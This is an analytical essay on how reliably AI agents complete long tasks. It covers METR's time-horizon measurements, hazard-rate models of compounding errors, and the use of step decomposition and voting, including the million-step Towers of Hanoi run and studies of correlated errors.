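The task lengths in METR's data, which Ord also used, are human times, so they do not depend on how long the agent runs or how many steps it takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts the same task, usually six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

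ln(P / (1 − P)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the data. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which P is 50%.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The first four rows below come from that release. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

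| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

With the enlarged set, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, compared with seven months in METR's original trend. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she considered her prediction much too conservative.

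METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows tenfold in a year.

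METR's series compares generations of models, which HORIZON's tests did not, and the breaking point has moved from minutes to days in under four years. This is strong evidence that compounding errors do not set a fixed limit on task length. It is weaker evidence that agents make fewer slips per step, because METR's longer tasks are also harder. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* attributes the progress to better reasoning and tool use as well as greater reliability.

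The pattern of failures also suggests that random slips are only part of the cause. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips were the only cause, nearly all the tasks would have had mixed results. Many of the failures seem to come from something the model could not do at all, and a more capable model might avoid them.

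Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another sign that a task's length only partly explains its difficulty. They reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

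### How far to trust the horizons

The longest horizons are the least certain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the enlarged set that would take a person eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. The November update added much longer tasks, but a figure of "about a working week" still warrants caution. Measured horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's rose by 55% when METR changed the set.

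The trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the resulting bias could change the doubling time as well, but this remains untested.

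Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, though they were growing at similar rates. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier ones. The people it times have little background on the task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new contractor two hours, rather than someone who knows the project.

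The November update included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations and that METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six current models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the research group expects of its employees.

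### From 50% to 99%

A company that leaves an agent to send payments overnight needs to know how long a task the agent can complete 99% of the time, which the 50% horizon doesn't measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that even 80% horizons are about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) quotes METR's original GPT-5 figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

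METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have followed similar trends to each other.

The optimists' best reply is that 99% reliability will arrive later, because every horizon grows at the same rate if the success curve keeps its shape. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, Ord's half-life model gives a 99% horizon of 35 minutes. METR's curve, with a fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, gives about 12 minutes. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an agent would reach 99% on a task of a given length about two years after reaching 50%. On the older trend, Ord's model implied four years.

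But the curve may not keep its shape. Suppose that in 5% of billing jobs the file is misleading in a way that the model never notices. The chance of success is then 0.95 × p^N, which stays below 95% however close p gets to 1, so there is no 99% horizon even if the 50% horizon keeps doubling. Success can exceed 95% only if the model starts noticing the misleading files, and a falling rate of random slips isn't evidence that it will.

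Data from real work suggest there may be such a ceiling. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how coding agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that, without human help, agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models.

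In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the 80% horizon inside OpenAI with an extrapolation from METR's results. He extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September and puts that at 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's is about 12 minutes. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which relies on a general index of model capability instead of direct measurements. Some real requests may also be impossible as written, and if more than a fifth were, no agent could reach 80% at any task length.

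The two OpenAI figures are hard to reconcile with steady compounding. If the hazard rate were constant, an agent that completes 80% of 12-minute tasks would complete about 4% of three-hour tasks, but the reported figure is 46%. The two figures may not cover the same months or mix of tasks, but the gap is very large. It suggests that success falls slowly with task length and that many failures occur even on short tasks. This supports the view that better models can take on much longer work, but it means that longer horizons alone won't make them dependable.

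How much this matters depends on how much harm a failure does. An agent with a 50% chance of success can be very useful for writing code, because a company can run tests and discard a bad result. In the billing job, a failed run may already have charged the customers.

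## Whether the chance of error falls, holds or rises during a run

After an agent has worked correctly for an hour, its chance of failing in the next minute may be higher than at the start, lower, or the same. Research on imitation learning suggests that the risk rises, because a mistake leads to situations the agent handles badly. In Ord's half-life model, the risk is constant. The success rates OpenAI reported from its own research decline so slowly with task length that the risk seems to fall. The difference matters most on tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon, where agents with the same horizon can have very different success rates.

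### Three shapes of the hazard rate

Engineers who study how long machine parts last often use the Weibull distribution, which covers all three cases. It gives the hazard rate after t minutes as

hazard = (k/L) × (t/L)^(k−1)

A larger L means a lower hazard throughout the run. The number k determines how the hazard changes over time. When k is 1, the hazard stays at 1/L, as in the half-life model. When k is below 1, the hazard falls with time, and when k is above 1, it rises, as it does for parts that wear out.

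The chance of getting through t minutes without failing is exp(−(t/L)^k). In terms of the 50% horizon h, this is

success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

which is the half-life formula when k = 1. The table shows what different values of k imply for agents with the same 50% horizon.

| Shape | Task of h/100 | Task of h/10 | Task of 4h | Task of 10h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.37 (falls quickly) | 88% | 74% | 31% | 20% |
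| k = 0.6 (falls) | 96% | 84% | 20% | 6% |
| k = 1 (constant) | 99.3% | 93% | 6% | 0.1% |
| k = 2 (rises) | 99.99% | 99.3% | 0.002% | practically 0 |

For the same 50% horizon h, an agent whose hazard falls during a run succeeds more often on tasks longer than h, and less often on shorter ones, than an agent whose hazard is constant. This makes high reliability harder to achieve. The horizon for a success rate s is h × (log₂(1/s))^(1/k). An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have a 99% horizon of 72 minutes if k were 2 (a rising hazard), nine minutes if k were 1 (constant), and 31 seconds if k were 0.6 (falling).

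### The evidence for a falling hazard

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published the following month, reports that Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model. Most were close to 0.6, and the estimate for people was about 0.37. A Weibull curve with k = 0.37 predicts that people succeed on 22% of METR's twelve-hour tasks. This is close to their actual success rate, which is far higher than the half-life model predicts.

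The analysis persuaded Ord that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate, because k was below 1 by a statistically significant margin for every model. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a curve with two adjustable numbers always fits at least as well as a special case of it with one. He also noted that k had barely changed as models improved. Newer models had a lower hazard at every point in a task, but it declined in much the same way as in older models.

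The data do not show that the Weibull curve is right. METR's logistic curve fitted slightly better in Hamilton's comparison. In a March 2026 research note, METR compared about a dozen ways of drawing the curve by how well each predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and the Weibull curve did about as well as most versions of the logistic. The two curves are nearly identical for tasks of medium difficulty but differ for the easiest and hardest tasks. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter under the Weibull curve, for example 30 seconds instead of ten minutes. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

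Occasional failures on very easy tasks also complicate the estimates. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on tasks that take a person a few seconds, so when a model fails some of them, the whole fitted curve becomes shallower. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record. Failures on trivial tasks can also lower the estimate of k. If an agent fails 2% of all tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as a badly written instruction, the curve will show a high risk of failure in the first seconds and a lower risk afterwards.

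### Why a falling average need not make any run safer

Failure rates averaged over many runs can make an agent appear to become more reliable as it works, even if the chance of failure stays constant within each run. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks carry a 1% chance of failure at every step and the other half carry a 10% chance. At the first step, the average chance of failure is 5.5%. After 20 steps, 82% of the runs on easy tasks are still going but only 12% of those on hard tasks, so easy tasks make up 87% of the remaining runs. The average chance of failure at the next step is then 2.2%, and it approaches 1% as the remaining runs on hard tasks fail.

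In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) traces this effect to demography. The frailest members of a generation tend to die first, so the group's death rate rises more slowly with age than any one person's risk. Ord had mentioned the possibility in a footnote to his original paper on half-lives.

METR's data are especially open to this problem because METR observes each task at only one length. Its curve therefore compares short tasks with different, longer ones, not the early part of a run with the late part. Zhao proves that a set of tasks that each have a constant hazard could produce any Weibull curve with a k of 1 or less. Such a set could also produce METR's logistic curve whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, and METR typically finds that it is about a fifth.

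If tasks of a given length differ in difficulty, the k fitted to the whole set is only a lower limit on the k within each task. So an estimate of 0.6 is compatible with a hazard that falls gently during every run, stays constant or rises. Zhao simulated tasks that had constant hazards but differed in difficulty. A Weibull curve fitted to the results had a k of 0.53, close to what Hamilton found for real agents.

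Real tasks that take a person the same time differ a great deal in how likely a model is to complete them. When a model attempts one of METR's tasks several times, the attempts all succeed or all fail in 83% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that the figure would be about 60% if the attempts were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and the time the task takes a person.

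Nguyen and Fithian estimated that missing quantity with a method from educational testing that infers how hard a question is from who gets it right. They modeled each task's difficulty as a combination of a smooth function of human time, a deviation shared by similar tasks, and a deviation specific to that task. Their estimates predicted results on unseen tasks better, on average, than METR's straight-line relationship on all twelve measures they used.

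The smooth function hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. If human time measured exposure to risk, agents would face almost no risk for those 28 minutes and then become vulnerable again. A simpler explanation is that human time is a poor guide to difficulty in that range. The problem mostly affects estimates for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new methods give nearly the same curves.

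### What repeated runs reveal

Several attempts at the same task provide information that a single success curve lacks. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed at a one-hour task twice in a row as at a two-hour task once. If the hazard falls during a run, the second hour is safer than the first, so two one-hour runs are riskier than one two-hour run. If the hazard rises, the two one-hour runs are less risky.

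Zhao turns this idea into a test. Let Z stand for the difficulty of a particular task, so that an agent completes it with probability exp(−Z(t/L)^k). The chance that two independent runs both succeed is the square of that:

exp(−2Z(t/L)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) × t/L)^k)

This is also the chance that one run succeeds on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. That ratio of lengths is 2 if the hazard is constant, more than 2 if it falls and less than 2 if it rises. Because the ratio doesn't depend on Z, the test still works when tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulties is the same at every length.

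In METR's two public sets of results, the test showed no model with a ratio clearly above 2. Five leading models in the older set, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had ratios clearly below 2. GPT-5's was about 1.23, with a 95% interval from 1.09 to 1.45. For these estimates, Zhao compared runs launched at different times, because a shared technical fault could make runs in the same batch succeed or fail together.

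The newer set gives weaker support. Only five leading models had enough runs from different batches, and three of them had intervals entirely below 2. The result also depends on how METR obtained the human times. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten leading models had an interval entirely below 2.

A low ratio could come from limits on what an agent can do as well as from compounding errors. An agent that always solved some tasks and never solved others would have a ratio of exactly 1, because the second run would always end like the first. GPT-5 came close to this pattern on many tasks near its horizon. Its ratio of 1.23 corresponds to a k of about 3.3, and such a steep rise in the chance of error resembles a barrier in each task more than a gradual build-up of mistakes.

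Treating k as a property of the run also assumes that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. Zhao points out that METR's data cannot test this assumption. If difficulty grows faster than the time humans need for a task, the ratio will be below 2 even if the agent's reliability stays constant during a run. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that runs get safer than for the claim that they get riskier.

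### The evidence for a rising hazard

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue that agents fail faster than p^N predicts as tasks get longer. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They grouped the tasks by how long they take a human: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and longer. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs. In the simpler harness, average success from the shortest group to the longest was 76.3%, 59.8%, 50.5% and 52.1%.

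One way to test whether errors compound faster than p^N is to treat the second group of tasks as twice as long as the first, shortest group, and the third as four times as long. If the hazard were constant, the success rate would be the square of the first group's rate in the second group and its fourth power in the third. Qwen3 30B would then have completed 33% of tasks in the third group, but it completed 22%. Mistral Nemo would have completed 29% in the second group, but it completed 12%.

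Those two cases aren't typical. Applying the fourth-power calculation to all ten models gives a different picture.

| Model | Shortest group | Third group, predicted | Third group, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Average of all ten | 76.3% | 45.6% | 50.5% |

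Eight of the ten models, including Mistral Nemo, did better than predicted in the third group. Average success also stopped falling between the third group and the fourth. A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces this pattern of an early drop followed by a plateau.

The effect of task length varied by kind of work. On a scale that gives credit for partly completed tasks, the average for software engineering fell from 0.90 in the group of shortest tasks to 0.44 in the longest, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues explain that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may require only four to eight tool calls from an agent, whereas a software task of similar human length requires 15 to 25. If each step carries a risk of failure, a curve plotted against human time mixes runs that have few steps with runs that have many.

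Khanal and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to correlated errors, meaning that an agent tends to make more mistakes after making one. There is good evidence for the tendency itself. For instance, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* that, in software engineering runs, 3.0% of steps following a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps following a wrong one.

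Correlation between errors does not by itself make long runs fail more often. Suppose that 100-step runs contain one error on average. About 37% of runs have no errors if errors are independent, but 90% have none if errors always come in bursts of ten. Correlation lowers the success rate when a first mistake causes additional mistakes and the run could have recovered from the first one alone. If one uncorrected mistake is enough to ruin a task, later ones don't change the result.

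Khanal and colleagues cite the share of runs that end before the agent has completed the first part of the task as a sign of correlated errors. This share rose from 1% in the shortest group of tasks to 25% in the longest for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. However, these runs went wrong near the beginning, before many errors could have built up, so the cause may be that long tasks have harder openings.

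The study also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent loses its way partway through a run. It counted a meltdown when an agent's last five actions were spread widely enough across different tools. DeepSeek V3 crossed this threshold in 4% of runs on the shortest tasks and 19% on the longest, typically around step 17. But the two models with the most apparent meltdowns also completed the largest share of the work in the longest tasks, and most of the other models had almost no meltdowns. The measure may therefore be detecting varied tool use as well as confusion.

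Better evidence comes from tests that lengthen a single kind of task. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total, the models made more new mistakes as a run went on, though models trained to reason were much less affected by their past errors. In the HORIZON tests, performance declined gently and then dropped sharply. In Mittal's artificial chains, by contrast, a constant-hazard curve fitted best in 28 of 36 cases. Together, these tests suggest that the hazard is constant or rising, but most of the models tested were already old by late 2026.

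### How repair changes the shape

An agent can make mistakes at a steady rate and still have a rising hazard. The repair model from Wang and colleagues shows how. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, and a contaminated run returns to clean with probability r or fails for good with probability b. If C and X are the shares of all runs that are clean and contaminated, their shares one step later are

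C′ = (1 − q)C + rX

X′ = qC + (1 − r − b)X

The table applies these equations with q = 0.03 and b = 0.05. The agent's chance of making a mistake is the same in every row, and only its chance of repairing one changes.

| Repair rate r | Clean after 100 steps | Not failed after 100 steps | Not failed after 1,000 steps | Hazard once it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 11% | practically 0 | 3.0% |
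| 5% | 23% | 31% | practically 0 | 1.3% |
| 10% | 36% | 44% | 0.02% | 0.88% |
| 25% | 58% | 64% | 1% | 0.46% |
| 50% | 73% | 77% | 7% | 0.26% |
| 90% | 83% | 86% | 22% | 0.15% |

The hazard, or chance of irreversible failure at the next step, starts at zero because a clean run must become contaminated before it can fail. Without repair, it rises to 1.7% after 20 steps and 2.8% after 100, as contaminated runs make up a larger share of those still going. With a repair rate of 25%, it levels off below 0.5% within about ten steps. The hazard therefore keeps rising during a run if the agent rarely repairs its mistakes, but stays low and nearly constant if it repairs them quickly.

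When r is much larger than q and b, the settled hazard is approximately

qb / (q + r + b)

Correcting more mistakes can therefore help as much as making fewer. Starting from the row with r = 10%, raising the repair rate to 25% increases the share of runs that survive 100 steps from 44% to 64%. Instead halving the rate of mistakes, from 3% to 1.5%, has almost exactly the same effect. Reducing b also helps. In the billing job, for example, the agent could check the total before each charge, making a wrong figure in its notes less likely to become a payment. But even with a repair rate of 90%, only 22% of runs survive 1,000 steps, because every mistake could still cause irreversible failure before the agent corrects it.

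A constant r is probably too optimistic for many tasks, because a wrong figure becomes harder to fix as more results depend on it. Wang and colleagues used a language model to trace the causes of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length, which gave the error many chances to spread.

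Those results cannot be used to estimate r, because the sample contains only failed runs and so omits those in which an agent repaired a mistake and succeeded. The early timing also does not show that the hazard falls. An agent may spend many steps searching or waiting after it goes wrong, which lengthens the run and makes the original fault appear earlier as a fraction of the total.

### Experiments that could decide

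Zhao proposes observing the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs and planted errors. For the billing job, researchers could prepare files with 3, 30 and 300 customers of the same kind and run each job many times. If the agent handles the last 30 customers in the long file as accurately as the first 30, the chance of a new mistake is constant. If it handles them worse, the researchers could plant a wrong database row early in some runs and compare them with untouched runs of the same length. More new mistakes after the planted row would show that earlier errors cause later ones, and the share of planted rows that the agent corrects would directly estimate r. If accuracy declined equally in both groups, the length of the run would be the more likely cause.

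Without such tests on current agents, METR's data cannot show that a run becomes safer as it continues. The falling average is still useful for forecasts over a mixture of tasks. An agent that has completed 20 steps is more likely to succeed than one that has just begun, because its task is probably one of the easier ones. But the average is a poor guide to managing a single long job. Splitting the job into short pieces that each start from a verified state should help if the hazard rises because mistakes accumulate in the agent's working record, but it won't help if the agent can't do some part of the job.

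## The case for small steps and voting

Many engineers would rather build software that catches a model's errors than wait for a model that makes fewer. One way is to split the task into tiny steps, send each step to several fresh model calls, and accept the answer that wins a vote. Each call starts from a short description of the current state, so the text of earlier mistakes cannot accumulate in its context.

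In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by copying the parts and taking majority votes. Hardware engineers later ran three copies of critical components. In 1978, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis extended the method to software with N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs from one specification and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give.

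### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Models that wrote out the whole solution in one response had managed five or six disks, or at most 63 moves, before their success rate collapsed.

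A separate model call made each move. The prompt contained the rules, the current position, the previous move and a simple strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that did not involve it. The model returned its move and the resulting position, and the harness passed both to the next call.

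For each move, the harness collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. About 0.1% of answers of ordinary length were wrong, but the error rate rose to about 10% beyond roughly 700 tokens, because the model was often repeating the same reasoning without making progress. Badly formatted answers tended to come from the same kind of confusion. When the researchers repaired the format instead of discarding the answer, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves.

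The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that more expensive reasoning models would have raised the total cost even with no errors and only one call per move. A short program can also solve the puzzle, as they acknowledge, but they wanted to test how long a language model could follow instructions without a mistake.

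### What a vote does to the error rate

Suppose each answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case. Each answer then raises the right answer's lead by one with probability p or lowers it by one with probability 1 − p, and voting stops when the lead reaches k or −k. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet one coin at a time until one has none left.

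Take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins, with w wrong votes and w + k right ones. Its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Reversing every vote produces a sequence that the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. Because every winning sequence has exactly one such counterpart, the right answer wins the whole vote with the same odds:

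chance of a correct step = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For s steps that must all be correct,

success = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With k = 1, this formula reduces to the baseline, p^s. If p is 99%, the odds that a single answer is correct are 99 to 1. A margin of two raises them to 9,801 to 1, a margin of three to about 970,000 to 1, and a margin of four to about 96 million to 1. The table shows the effect on a task of a million steps.

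| Margin k | p = 90% | p = 99% | p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 37% |
| 3 | practically 0 | 36% | 99.9% |
| 4 | practically 0 | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 6 | 15% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

At p = 99%, raising k by one lets the system take 99 times as many steps with the same chance of success. The margin therefore only has to grow with the logarithm of the task's length. For a required success rate t, it is approximately

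k = ln(s / ln(1/t)) / ln(p/(1 − p))

rounded up. For 90% success, a margin of two is enough for a thousand steps, four for a million and five for a billion.

The lead grows by 2p − 1 per vote on average, so a step takes about k/(2p − 1) answers. If one call costs c, the whole run costs about

c × s × k / (2p − 1)

If each call is correct with probability p = 99% and the voting margin is k = 4, a million steps need about 4.1 million calls. At p = 60%, a 90% chance of completing all million steps would require a margin of 40 and about 200 calls per step. The calls for one step can run at the same time, so voting increases cost more than running time.

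The steps have to be small because long answers seldom match. If a call made a thousand moves, each with a 99% chance of being right, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and the rest would still cost money. In Meyerson and colleagues' model, the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

### The conditions

Someone has to know the right way to split the task. In the million-step run, the researchers supplied both the split and the strategy. They also tried a version in which agents vote on how to split a multiplication problem. It solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers, but arithmetic is more clearly defined than most work.

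Each step must also make sense on its own. A Hanoi position contains everything needed to choose the next move, but a programmer halfway through a redesign may need to know why an earlier choice was made or which alternatives failed.

Voting works only if the harness can detect when two answers agree. This is simple in Towers of Hanoi, where correct answers for a given step are identical, but harder for summary emails, since two good ones may not share a sentence. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to judge whether answers are equivalent, and other systems use trained verifiers to choose among whole runs. When a step has external effects, the vote must be on proposed actions, before any is executed, so that a billing agent can propose a charge five times but the harness sends only one.

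Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, though it doesn't need a majority. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and two different wrong answers 30% of the time each, a large enough margin will still select the right one. If it gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, voting lowers the chance of selecting the right answer from 40% with one vote to 23% with a margin of three and under 2% with a margin of ten.

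The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that every step has the same p. Fresh calls with the same prompt are separate random draws, but they all get the same input, so an ambiguous billing file can lead every call to vote for the same wrong charge.

Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared errors by running GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 moves, and no move went wrong both times. This rules out the possibility that most errors repeat, but a few hard moves could still go wrong repeatedly. In the full run, one move needed 18 votes because the model kept reading a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and identifying the top disk as 14 instead of 2. The right answer eventually won, but the run could have failed if the model had been slightly more likely to misread that position.

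### Programs that fail together

Software engineers had already learned not to assume that separately written programs fail independently. The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, using the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment.

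In a million further tests, six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Different programmers had made the same subtle mistakes. For example, four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision.

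Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming could be much less reliable than the theory predicted, but not that it was useless. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment can justify the assumption that versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems require.

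In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many agents made the same geometrical mistake, drawing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

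Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and almost any two partners would outvote it. Voting removed rare mistakes like these, but about a third of the groups still failed, nearly always on roughly the same 400 tests, where mistakes were common across programs.

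### Correlated errors among language models

Using different models reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If that continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but voting will catch a smaller share of them.

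A panel's size can therefore be misleading. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth from n, the number of judges, and r, the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and scored them against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges was r = 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/r, or about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

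Many of those questions also divide people, so they are a harsh test. Programming problems with a definite answer are closer to the steps in an agent's work. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 224 such problems. Voting among five programs from a mixture of models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have given. This fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model, as all the votes did in the million-step run. The best single model was 98% reliable, slightly better than the best pair of models at 97%.

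These percentages show why p should be measured on the hardest steps as well as on average. They don't apply directly to tiny steps, because whole programs are much larger than single Hanoi moves.

### The hard step

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) shows what happens when a few steps are much harder than the rest. Its second puzzle, after the Towers of Hanoi, is Checkers Jumping. A row of red checkers and a row of blue ones face each other across an empty cell, and the player must swap the two groups by sliding and jumping. With 13 checkers on each side, the solution takes 195 moves.

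In the first test, splitting the task into one call per move generally worked better than a single long response. It also usually beat restarting the model from its latest position and letting it make several moves at a time, so isolating each move helped beyond keeping the text short. GPT-5.2, however, did better with restarts on larger boards.

In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any move. In Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers a side, it failed on a few moves more than half the time. In these failures, it usually chose the right move but copied the board incorrectly, leaving one checker out of a long run of identical ones. The next call received the incorrect board as the true position and had no history to check it against. Because most votes contained the same error, voting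 could not correct it.

| Method, with o4-mini | 11 a side (143 moves) | 12 a side (168 moves) | 13 a side (195 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| One call per move, with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition (LEAD) gives the model back a little context. The harness first samples the next move several times and accepts it if all the answers agree. If they differ, the harness prompts the model to play eight moves ahead, starting from the current position and from the one before. It discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote on the disputed move, and voting continues until one answer leads by three.

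This works because a move can be hard from one starting point and easy from another. With 15 checkers on each side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when the response began with that move, and every time when it began two moves earlier. Different models also struggled with different moves, so mixing models might help more here than it did in the programming tests.

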